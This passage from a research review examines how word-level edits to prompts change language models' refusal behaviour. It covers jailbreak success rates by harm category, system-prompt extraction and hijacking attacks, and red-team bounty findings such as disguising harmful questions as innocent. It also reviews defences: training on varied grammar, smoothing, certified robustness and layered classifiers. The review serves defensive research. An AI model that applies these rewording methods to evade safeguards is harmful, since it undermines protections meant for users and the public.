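| Copyright and other third-party rights | 29% | 54% | +25 |
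| Risky government decisions | 34% | 48% | +14 |
| Unreviewed professional advice | 78% | 67% | −11 |
| Harm to individual rights or well-being | 79% | 67% | −12 |
| Adult content | 83% | 64% | −19 |
| Political activities | 86% | 70% | −16 |
| Impersonation | 88% | 64% | −24 |
| Undisclosed use of AI | 94% | 67% | −27 |

Averaged over all 16 categories, the jailbreaks raised the success rate by 13 points, from 41% to 54%. The rate rose by an average of 31 points in the first ten categories but fell by an average of 18 points in the last six.

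The mix of categories could greatly change the headline result. If the same results are weighted by the mix of topics in the AdvBench sample, excluding two requests in a category that Chu and colleagues did not test, the average rises from about 10% to 44%, a gain of 34 points instead of 13.

Chu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why jailbreaks can do worse than the original question: some models recognize familiar jailbreak text and refuse any question that comes with it, while others can't understand an encoded or translated question. But in the last six categories the models seldom refused the original questions, so these categories mostly test whether the extra text interferes with answering.

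The choice of measure also affects which categories look well protected. Three annotators from different regions agreed that four categories (illegal activities, hate and harassment, terrorist content, and physical harm) violate general moral principles. Chu and colleagues call these four challenging to jailbreak because their success rates were only 37% to 42%. But they were also among the categories where jailbreaks most increased the success rate over the original questions.

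The gains probably overstate the effect of rewording alone. Several of the jailbreaks could modify a prompt up to 50 times, and one could sample 50 answers, while the baseline came from asking the question directly. The estimates are also imprecise because each category has only ten questions. If a model answers five of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 24% to 76%.

### Which requests do models refuse without any edits?

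Xie and colleagues measured refusal of unedited requests on a larger scale, giving 56 models ten requests from each of SORRY-Bench's 44 categories. In 36 categories, the models fulfilled fewer than half the requests on average. Average fulfilment was lowest, at 9% to 11%, for harassment, sexual crimes and crimes involving children. Most models readily gave legal advice, but Gemini 1.5 Flash refused all ten of those requests.

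Some of these differences reflect a developer's policy. GPT-4o answered most requests for advice on adult topics but refused all ten requests for sexually explicit writing. Xie and colleagues point out that this matches the rules OpenAI published in May 2024, which allowed discussion of adult topics but not erotica. An edit that raises compliance may be correcting over-refusal if the developer allows the requests, but would be causing a safety failure if the developer prohibits them.

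Policies also change between versions. The overall fulfilment rate rose from 12% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 35% for its successor, Llama 3, and fell from 33% for Gemini Pro to 7% for Gemini 1.5. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, so a current study would need to measure its own baseline for each category.

### What is known about word edits by category

Of the 17 jailbreaks that Chu and colleagues tested, DrAttack is the closest to a word edit. It replaces words with harmless-sounding synonyms, but it also splits the request into pieces, so the results can't isolate the effect of the synonyms. The table gives the success rates for six of the 16 categories and the overall average.

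| Category | GPT-4, original | GPT-4, DrAttack | Llama 3.1 8B, original | Llama 3.1 8B, DrAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activities | 0% | 50% | 0% | 53% |
| Hate and harassment | 0% | 80% | 10% | 13% |
| Terrorist content | 0% | 70% | 10% | 13% |
| Disinformation | 10% | 90% | 0% | 20% |
| Impersonation | 90% | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| Undisclosed use of AI | 90% | 80% | 100% | 30% |
| All 16 categories | 38% | 79% | 39% | 32% |

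On Llama 3.1, DrAttack got answers to about half of the questions about illegal activities, none of which the model had answered before. But success rates fell so much in other categories, such as impersonation, that the average dropped from 39% to 32%.

The two models also differed in which categories were vulnerable. Illegal activities had the lowest success rate of all 16 categories on GPT-4 and one of the highest on Llama 3.1. With so few questions, the exact order isn't reliable, but the gaps for hate and terrorist content are large enough to suggest that a category's vulnerability depends on the model.

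Chu and colleagues suspect that some models have extra safeguards against specific English phrases in severe harm categories. On terrorist-content questions put to Llama 3.1, a jailbreak that kept the original wording never succeeded, while translation into Zulu succeeded 40% of the time. If particular English words caused the refusals, replacing them should also have helped. But DrAttack, which replaces words, succeeded 13% of the time, barely more than the 10% for the original questions, so these results only weakly support the idea.

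There is even less evidence for simpler edits, apart from the past-tense rewording's weaker results on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Xie and colleagues' main results give only overall rates for their linguistic variants, including the 19-point rise for GPT-4o when requests used technical terms. That rise is about 84 of 440 requests. With ten requests per category, it must have involved at least nine categories but could have left the other 35 unchanged.

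### A new dataset may not contain new categories

Researchers often repeat a test on a second benchmark to support a claim that an edit works broadly. Suppose someone develops an edit using requests for soup recipes from one cookbook. They could try it on soup recipes from another cookbook to check whether it depends on one author's phrasing, or on requests for bicycle repairs to check whether it depends on the topic. An edit that passes one of these tests could still fail the other.

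Two safety benchmarks may share topics and phrasing. According to Xie and colleagues, every unsafe request in AdvBench is a command, so success on another set of commands about hacking and weapons would be little evidence that word edits work on questions or on requests about harassment. Intent laundering had similar success rates on AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, but the three cover overlapping kinds of harm, so the averages could still include a category where it rarely works.

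Xie and colleagues found that only 26 of SORRY-Bench's 440 requests were identical to ones in the datasets they had drawn on. A check for identical requests misses those that were merely reworded, so they also compared the requests by their shared words.

A stronger test would be to develop an edit on some harm categories and try it on others, using requests written by different people. The results would be reported separately for each category, next to the rate for the unedited requests. None of the word-edit studies described so far did all of this.

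### Other attacks on chat models

Moving to a new task is a bigger change than moving to a new category, because success means something different. In 2024, Shu and colleagues applied one incremental editing method to three attack tasks:

- Jailbreaking used 7,000 prompts, made by pairing 70 ready-made jailbreaks with 100 harmful questions.
- System prompt extraction tried to make a model reveal instructions that it was supposed to keep private.
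- Prompt hijacking tried to make a model ignore those instructions and end its response with a fixed phrase.

For the word-level version, software ranked the words by importance and GPT-4 supplied synonyms. The edits built up for up to 50 rounds or until the attack succeeded. The table shows the success rates of the original and word-edited prompts.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
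| Jailbreaking | 29% → 48% | 23% → 31% |
| System prompt extraction | 39% → 59% | 27% → 39% |
| Prompt hijacking | 33% → 38% | 25% → 28% |

Attacks succeeded more often on every task, but the gain was much smaller for hijacking. Shu and colleagues attribute this to hijacking's stricter success test, which required the response to end with the exact phrase. Rewriting whole sentences did better than replacing words in all six comparisons, by 1 to 3 points, and needed fewer rounds.

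However, the original prompts had one attempt and the edited prompts had up to 50, and Shu and colleagues don't report a test that repeated the original prompts 50 times. A tiny chance of success per attempt would be enough to explain the results. Of the jailbreak prompts that first failed on GPT-3.5, about 27% later succeeded. If each failed prompt had a 0.62% chance of succeeding whenever someone sent it again unchanged, 50 attempts would give the same result:

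$$1 - (1 - 0.0062)^{50} \approx 0.27$$

Without the comparison, the gains are only an upper limit on what the edits contributed. The edits may still have had an effect, since the model's answers may not have varied that much. The jailbreaking prompts also contained a jailbreak before they were edited, so some edits probably changed the text around the harmful question. A gain on these prompts could mean that the edits repaired a known template the model had learned to refuse, rather than made a plain harmful request acceptable.

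In all three tasks, verbs and adjectives made up roughly two-thirds or more of the words selected for editing. Shu and colleagues take this as a sign that such words strongly affect the models' decisions. But BERT chose the words, so the pattern may reflect BERT's behavior more than that of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2.

### Ordinary tasks

Word edits can also change how well a model does harmless work. In 2023, *PromptRobust* covered 13 datasets, including film reviews, grammar, translation and maths. For each dataset, the researchers searched for edits to the instruction that made a model do worse across many examples. They measured the relative loss:

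$$\text{loss} = 1 - \frac{\text{score with edited instruction}}{\text{score with original instruction}}$$

A fall in accuracy from 90% to 60%, for instance, is a loss of 33%. The average loss in the detailed results is 31% for TextFooler and 33% for BERT-ATTACK, lower than the 39% in the paper's introduction. Losses varied widely between tasks.

| Task | TextFooler | BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a passage answers a question | 50% | 52% |
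| Maths problems | 49% | 42% |
| Judging grammar | 43% | 45% |
| Film-review sentiment | 35% | 34% |
| Reading comprehension | 25% | 31% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 21% | 40% |
| Translation, IWSLT dataset | 27% | 12% |
| Translation, United Nations documents | 15% | 10% |

BERT-ATTACK did about twice as much damage as TextFooler on knowledge questions and less than half as much on one of the translation sets. An editing method that works well on one task may therefore be a poor choice for another.

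Some of the loss may have come from damaged instructions, since people had earlier judged that many of TextFooler's edits changed the meaning. The researchers report that at least 85% of the people they asked found the edited prompts acceptable, but an acceptable edit can still change the task slightly. When they added three worked examples to the prompt, the average loss across all types of edit fell from about a third to 21%. Because the examples showed the model what to do, this drop suggests that unclear instructions caused part of the original loss.

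Newer studies still find that models are sensitive to wording, but they don't repeat the same test. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks dropped by several points even in the largest models it tested. Claude Opus 4.5 had drops comparable to those of open models. The paper's "word-level" edits are typos and spacing changes, which this report counts as character-level. These drops look smaller than the losses from 2023, but the difference doesn't show that models have improved, because the earlier researchers searched for edits that did damage.

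*LANTERN* (2026) found that superficial changes to the format of the answers hurt performance less than changes to the logic of the choices. Models trained to follow instructions were more resilient than models with only pretraining. Llama-based models varied the most, with an average drop in accuracy of about 4%. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reviews many studies in which word edits and paraphrases changed results even though the meaning stayed the same. It relies partly on older work, so it doesn't independently confirm that current models have the same problem.

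Models can also react too little to a word change. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) found that models often mishandled small edits that reversed a task's meaning, such as changing a quantifier. For example, a model asked for the cheapest recipe instead of the most expensive might still look for the most expensive. In a jailbreak, an edit could accidentally make a harmful request milder, and a model that overlooked the change might still answer the original. A judge that checked only the edited request would miss that the model had answered the harmful one.

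### What carries over?

The editing method transfers most easily. TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK, both built for classifiers, found damaging edits to instructions for chat models, and Shu and colleagues' program raised success on three attack tasks. In each case the program ran a new search for each prompt or dataset, so these results don't show that any particular edit works in more than one setting.

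Specific edits transfer much less well. Many can't be tried on another topic, because a request about bicycles is unlikely to contain the word "lentils" to swap for "pulses". A change of tense or a rewritten general instruction can apply more widely. The edited instructions in *PromptRobust* worked on many examples of the same task, but the researchers made new ones for each dataset.

DrAttack gives a rough measure of how much better a method can transfer than the prompts it produces. When Chu and colleagues ran its search separately on eight models, it succeeded on 60% of questions on average, about 20 points above the baseline. When they sent the prompts it had produced for Vicuna to the same eight models, the average was 45%, only 4 points above the baseline. For questions about illegal activities on Llama 3.1, the separate search succeeded 53% of the time and the Vicuna prompts 3%.

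Shu and colleagues also found that edited prompts from GPT-3.5 transferred poorly to Llama 2 and Gemma, in both hijacking and jailbreaking. In *PromptRobust*, edits found on ChatGPT reduced GPT-4's performance by only 8% on average, compared with 18% for ChatGPT. Nobody searched for edits on GPT-4 directly, so the smaller drop may be due to GPT-4 being more robust rather than to poor transfer.

Models are sensitive to wording in all these tasks, but this sensitivity doesn't seem to predict how easily word edits will jailbreak a model. *PromptRobust* found that edits of all types reduced Llama 2 13B's performance on ordinary tasks by 51%, far more than they reduced the performance of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. In Shu and colleagues' jailbreaking test, word edits had more effect on GPT-3.5, adding 19 points compared with 8 on Llama 2 13B. The comparison is rough because it covers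 only two models and the tests used different edits, but it fits the idea that causing an error is different from getting a useful answer.

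## What makes refusal less sensitive to wording?

Refusal depends less on wording when safety training covers more ways of phrasing a request, or when a separate classifier checks both the prompt and the model's answer. Neither removes the problem, and some defences designed for gibberish suffixes do little against word edits. A defence can also look effective because it refuses many harmless requests, so its gains are hard to judge without knowing its over-refusal rate and how much computation it adds.

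### More varied grammar in the training data

Klerings and colleagues found that models refuse commands more readily than most other forms, and looked for the cause in the data used to train three families of open models after pretraining. They used a program to label the last sentence of each English prompt as a command or a question. Commands made up 81% to 87% of these prompts across the training stages of Olmo-3, 60% to 82% across those of Tulu-3, and 59% and 81% at the two stages of Apertus.

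To test whether this imbalance matters, they fine-tuned three copies of the Llama-3.1-8B base model on a tenth of the examples from Tulu-3's first training stage. One copy got no safety examples, one got safety examples phrased only as commands, and one got safety examples that a language model had rephrased in varied grammatical forms. In the last two, safety examples made up 1% of the data instead of the original 10%, to limit over-refusal. The table shows ASR@10 on JailbreakBench's harmful requests.

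| Form of the request | No safety examples | Commands only | Varied grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Noun phrase in place of the verb | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Present question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Future question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |

Retraining on safety examples with more varied grammar cut average attack success across the eight grammatical forms from 41% to 12%. Success fell from 85% to 8% for conditionals but rose from 0% to 23% for commands, which became the most successful form. Klerings and colleagues suggest that this happened because fewer of the safety examples were now commands, while most of the other training examples still were. Scores on four tests of general ability changed by less than 3 points. The researchers don't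 report how often the retrained models refuse harmless requests.

Klerings and colleagues call the experiment a causal test because the copies differed only in their safety examples. They don't call balancing the grammar a complete fix, since any dataset has some biases and nobody can balance them all. A model trained on balanced grammar could still learn to rely on particular words or a particular tone.

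The comparison may also exaggerate what a developer would gain. In the real data for Olmo-3 and Tulu-3, the safety prompts were already more evenly split between commands and questions than the other prompts, but the finished models were still sensitive to grammar. The copy with no safety examples was sensitive too, with success rates from 27% to 90%, so the phrasing of safety examples can't be the only cause.

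Two general training methods didn't solve the problem either. Deep alignment trains a model to resume refusing after it has begun a harmful answer. In Gemma-2 9B, it narrowed the gap between commands and the most vulnerable form from 25 to 19 points. Circuit breakers scramble a model's internal representation of harmful content. They worked well on harmful commands, but most requests in other forms didn't trigger them and got an ordinary refusal instead. Models with circuit breakers also refused more of JailbreakBench's harmless requests.

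### Training without the refusal statement

The answers in safety training matter as well as the prompts. Many begin with a stock line such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then explain why. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, suspected that repeating the stock line teaches a model to connect it with alarming words. They fine-tuned four open models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the answers.

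The table shows how often two of the models complied. OKTest is another set of harmless questions that look dangerous, and MaliciousInstruct is a set of 100 harmful requests.

| Model and safety answers | XSTest, harmless | OKTest, harmless | AdvBench, harmful | MaliciousInstruct, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, stock line and explanation | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, explanation only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
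| Llama-3.1-8B, explanation naming the request | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B, stock line and explanation | 49% | 55% | 1% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, explanation only | 75% | 77% | 4% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B, explanation naming the request | 83% | 85% | 6% | 8% |

Dropping the stock line greatly reduced over-refusal but led to a few more answers to harmful requests. On four jailbreak-style benchmarks, though, average harmful compliance fell slightly, from 21% to 20% for Llama and from 16% to 15% for Mistral. The method adds no computation when the model is in use.

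Repeating the same line seems to cause some of the drop in questions answered, whatever the line says. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every explanation, Llama answered 44% of the XSTest questions, compared with 71% without it. With fifteen differently worded refusal statements, it answered 55%, which was better than with one fixed line but still worse than with none.

Kim and Kim then tested directly whether a refusal statement ties a model's refusals to particular keywords. They chose five keywords and trained a separate model for each. In each model's training data, the refusal statement appeared only in answers to harmful requests containing that model's keyword, which made up about 51 of the 256 safety answers. The rest gave only an explanation. Each model then answered 50 harmless questions for each keyword.

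| Keyword in the question | No refusal statements | Statement tied to this keyword | Statement tied to another keyword (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 83.0% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 82.5% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42.0% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 65.5% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88.5% |

As Kim and Kim expected, compliance was lowest in every row when the statement was tied to the keyword in the question. The evidence is weaker for "money", because compliance on those questions fell to 42% even when the statement was tied to a different word. Only the further drop of 6 points, or three questions, was specific to "money". The drop for "kill" was also just three questions.

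They also examined which part of a prompt most influenced the first token of Llama's answer. It was a risky word in 48 of 79 XSTest questions after training with the stock line, and in none after training with explanations only.

Changing the training answers raised Llama's compliance on XSTest more than SCANS, a method that steers a finished model's activations while it runs. Compliance was 39% after training with the stock line and 71% after training with explanations. Adding SCANS raised these figures to 52% and 74%.

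These results mostly concern harmless questions. Kim and Kim didn't test whether a model trained with explanations only is harder to jailbreak by removing an alarming word from a harmful request.

### Reasoning before answering

A model can also reason about what a user wants before deciding whether to refuse, which should, in principle, make its decision depend less on how the request is phrased. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, describes training models to recall the relevant parts of a written safety policy and reason through them before answering. *FalseReject* (2025) uses structured reasoning to reduce over-refusal.

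There is little direct evidence that this helps against word edits. The studies described so far don't compare the same model with and without such training. Reasoning also uses extra tokens, even on harmless requests if the model reasons about every request.

### Filters, paraphrasing and smoothing

Developers can also add defences around the model without retraining it. These differ in how much they depend on the wording of the prompt.

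| Defence | How it works | Dependence on the prompt's wording | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Reads the prompt and blocks it if it looks harmful | Direct | One classifier run |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks text that a language model finds very improbable | Direct, but only on how unusual the wording is | One run of a small model |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model rewrite the prompt before the main model sees it | Weaker, since the exact words change | One extra model response |
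| Random smoothing | Makes several randomly altered copies and follows the majority of the responses | Depends on whether small changes restore the refusal | One model response per copy |
| Output classifier | Reads the answer and blocks it if it looks harmful | Indirect, through the answer | One classifier run over the answer |

Lin and colleagues tested four defences against their word-editing attack, Perceived-importance Flatten, on Llama 2 13B Chat. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 100% of AdvBench requests. Success fell to 11.2% with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, 69.4% with a perplexity filter, 81.6% with paraphrasing by GPT-4, and 95.6% with SmoothLLM, a form of random smoothing. An attack adapted to Llama Guard 3 raised success against it to 60.7%.

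The classifier may have done well because this attack mostly leaves the words that name the harm in place. Against PAIR, which rewrites the whole prompt, it lowered the success rate only from 56.2% to 51.1%. So the 11.2% result doesn't show that a safety classifier stops most rewording.

Paraphrasing probably failed for a different reason. A good paraphrase keeps the intent of the request, so the main model receives the same harmful request in new words, which may not trigger a refusal either. Paraphrasing is better suited to stopping attacks that depend on an exact string, because rewriting the prompt destroys that string.

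Random smoothing has a similar limitation. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) changes random characters in each copy of the prompt, because gibberish suffixes often stop working after small changes. If the model refuses each altered copy with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that most of N copies lead to a refusal, for odd N, is:

$$P(\text{majority refuses}) = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

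If a model independently refuses each of nine randomly altered copies of a prompt with probability 0.7, a majority vote results in refusal about 90% of the time. If the probability is 0.3, voting results in refusal only about 10% of the time, compared with 30% for a single copy. Voting strengthens the model's existing tendency. A few typos may ruin a gibberish suffix, but a request in ordinary words usually stays readable, so the model may respond to most copies as it did to the original.

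These success rates again count useless answers as successes, and the comparison leaves out over-refusal and the cost of running each defence. A filter that blocked every prompt would have scored 0%, the best possible score, so developers can't choose a defence from these numbers alone.

### Guarantees against synonym swaps

Tests like these cover only the attacks that someone tried. Certified robustness offers a proof instead. Suppose a text x has words w₁ to w_n, and each word has a set S(w_i) containing the word itself and its allowed replacements. A certificate for a classifier F proves that no combination of these replacements changes the label:

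$$F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(w_1) \times \dots \times S(w_n)$$

Even a short text has too many edited versions to check one by one. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) calculated limits on the classifier's scores for all the versions at once. They started with the range of embedding values that each word's replacements could take and calculated the range of possible values at each layer of the classifier. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for any other label, no allowed swap can change the result.

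On film reviews, classifiers trained with this method were 75% accurate under attack, compared with 8% for normally trained ones. But the calculated ranges tend to widen at each layer, which makes the method hard to use on large language models.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) can certify larger classifiers because it doesn't need to look inside them. It makes many copies of a text with randomly chosen synonyms and uses the label that the classifier gives most often. If g_A is the share of copies with the most common label and g_B is the share with the runner-up, the result is safe from every allowed edit when:

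$$g_A - g_B > 2q$$

Here q is the most that an allowed edit could change either share. It is small when a word and its replacement have nearly the same synonyms, because the random copies then look much the same whichever word was in the original. For example, if the shares are 90% and 10%, the guarantee holds for q = 0.3 but not for q = 0.45. The method needs many classifier runs for each text. Because the shares are estimated from a sample, the guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty.

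Both methods used synonym lists drawn from word embeddings, and the guarantees cover only swaps on those lists, not a change of tense, a deleted phrase or a description that takes several words. A longer list would cover more attacks but make a certificate harder to obtain. It would also contain more false synonyms, so the classifier would have to give the same label to texts with different meanings.

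Such a guarantee is difficult to extend to a chat model's answers because the model produces a sequence of tokens instead of a single label. Each token affects the next, so a small change at the start can lead to a completely different answer. Many different responses also count as refusals. A proof would have to cover every possible response and the judge that decides which ones are refusals.

A developer could instead certify a separate classifier that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. But the certificate would only prove that the label stays the same under the edits it covers. If the classifier wrongly labelled the original request as harmless, it would also let through every version with those edits.

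### Layered classifiers

The best-tested defences combine several classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system Anthropic developed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier estimates after every token how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate gets too high.

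The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The researchers had a language model without safety training generate example requests and answers from this list, then had the examples translated, paraphrased and altered in other ways. Training on more kinds of alteration generally made the classifiers more robust. Klerings and colleagues similarly found that safety training works better when it covers more varied wording.

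Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten weapons-related questions. After an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, none of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it too strict to use.

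The most successful reports mainly used two strategies. The red teamers reworded harmful questions to look innocent, or got very long answers that scored well because of their length. Sharma and colleagues believe the scoring greatly overrated the usefulness of many of these answers. Even a model without safety training successfully answered only about 16% of a sample of the red teamers' prompts, probably because the rewording had changed the meaning of many of the questions.

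In the same sample, ordinary safety training lowered the success rate from about 16% to 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and then adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%.

A later version, built to block help with chemical weapons, was much cheaper, adding 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it cut jailbreak success from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, and by more on harmless chemistry questions. The human red teamers hadn't attacked this cheaper version, so their results don't apply to it.

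In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt, because an output classifier that sees only the answer can miss harm that is clear only in context. The exchange classifier was more robust but needed 50% more computing. To reduce this, they had a small classifier check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

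In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, which uses activations that the guarded model has already computed:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^{\top} \psi_t + b)$$

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, W and b are learned values, and σ converts the result to a probability of harm. The probe uses almost no compute, and it sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores.

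In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older system | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
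| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

If the older system increased the computing needed to run the model by about 23.7%, the figure Sharma and colleagues reported, the newest would increase it by less than 1%.

The gain in robustness is less certain. Red teamers found one serious vulnerability in the newest system in about 198,000 attempts. With a single case, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which includes the older system's rate. The refusal rate of 0.050% is well below the earlier paper's 0.38%, but closer to the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older system.

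Even when the refusal rate across all traffic is low, it can be higher for some users. Most people never ask about chemistry or biology, but the probe wrongly flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. No red teamer in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions for either of the last two systems in the table, but experts outside the programme found some for the two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

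These classifiers seem well suited to catching word-edit jailbreaks because, even if an edit makes a prompt look harmless, any real harmful help still has to appear in the answer. An output or exchange classifier may detect it there. But neither paper measured success for word edits alone. The classifiers also cover only weapons capable of mass harm, so they wouldn't stop a reworded request for help with harassment or fraud.

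### Evaluations that control vocabulary

Any of these defences can look better or worse depending on the words in the test. Zhang and colleagues argue that safety evaluations should control vocabulary, because a benchmark's refusal rate depends on which words its prompts contain. They suggest this as a next step and haven't built such a benchmark.

XSTest pairs harmless and unsafe questions that share alarming words. A fuller design would add versions of both without those words, giving the same four groups as Kwon's test but with matched prompts. For instance, "stop" could replace "kill" in the harmless question about killing a Python process. The unsafe question paired with it would need the same kind of edit, and people would have to check that its intent stayed the same.

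If r is the refusal rate for each of the four groups, the average effects of harm and alarming words are:

$$E_{\text{harm}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_{\text{harmful, alarming}} - r_{\text{harmless, alarming}}) + (r_{\text{harmful, neutral}} - r_{\text{harmless, neutral}})\big]$$

$$E_{\text{words}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_{\text{harmful, alarming}} - r_{\text{harmful, neutral}}) + (r_{\text{harmless, alarming}} - r_{\text{harmless, neutral}})\big]$$

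A good model should have a high E_harm and an E_words close to zero. The table gives invented results for two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | 95% | 90% |
| Harmful, neutral words | 60% | 88% |
| Harmless, alarming words | 50% | 6% |
| Harmless, neutral words | 2% | 2% |
| Effect of harm | 51.5 points | 85 points |
| Effect of words | 41.5 points | 3 points |

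A benchmark containing only harmful requests with alarming words would rank Model A higher, even though Model A refuses half of the harmless questions with such words and fails to refuse many harmful requests without them. A benchmark needs all four groups, harmful and harmless requests with and without alarming words, to show this. The same design could test a defence by measuring whether the defence reduces the effect of alarming words on refusal without also reducing the effect of harm.

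Matching the prompts is the hard part because some harmful words have no neutral synonym. Replacing one word with several would change a prompt's length and perhaps its grammar, so the harmless prompts would need similar changes to keep the comparison fair.

Different models also react to different words, so prompts worded neutrally for one model may still trigger refusals in another. Measuring how every word in the vocabulary shifts a model's activations requires access to its internals, but researchers could also run paired tests on closed models by inserting or replacing words and comparing the answers.
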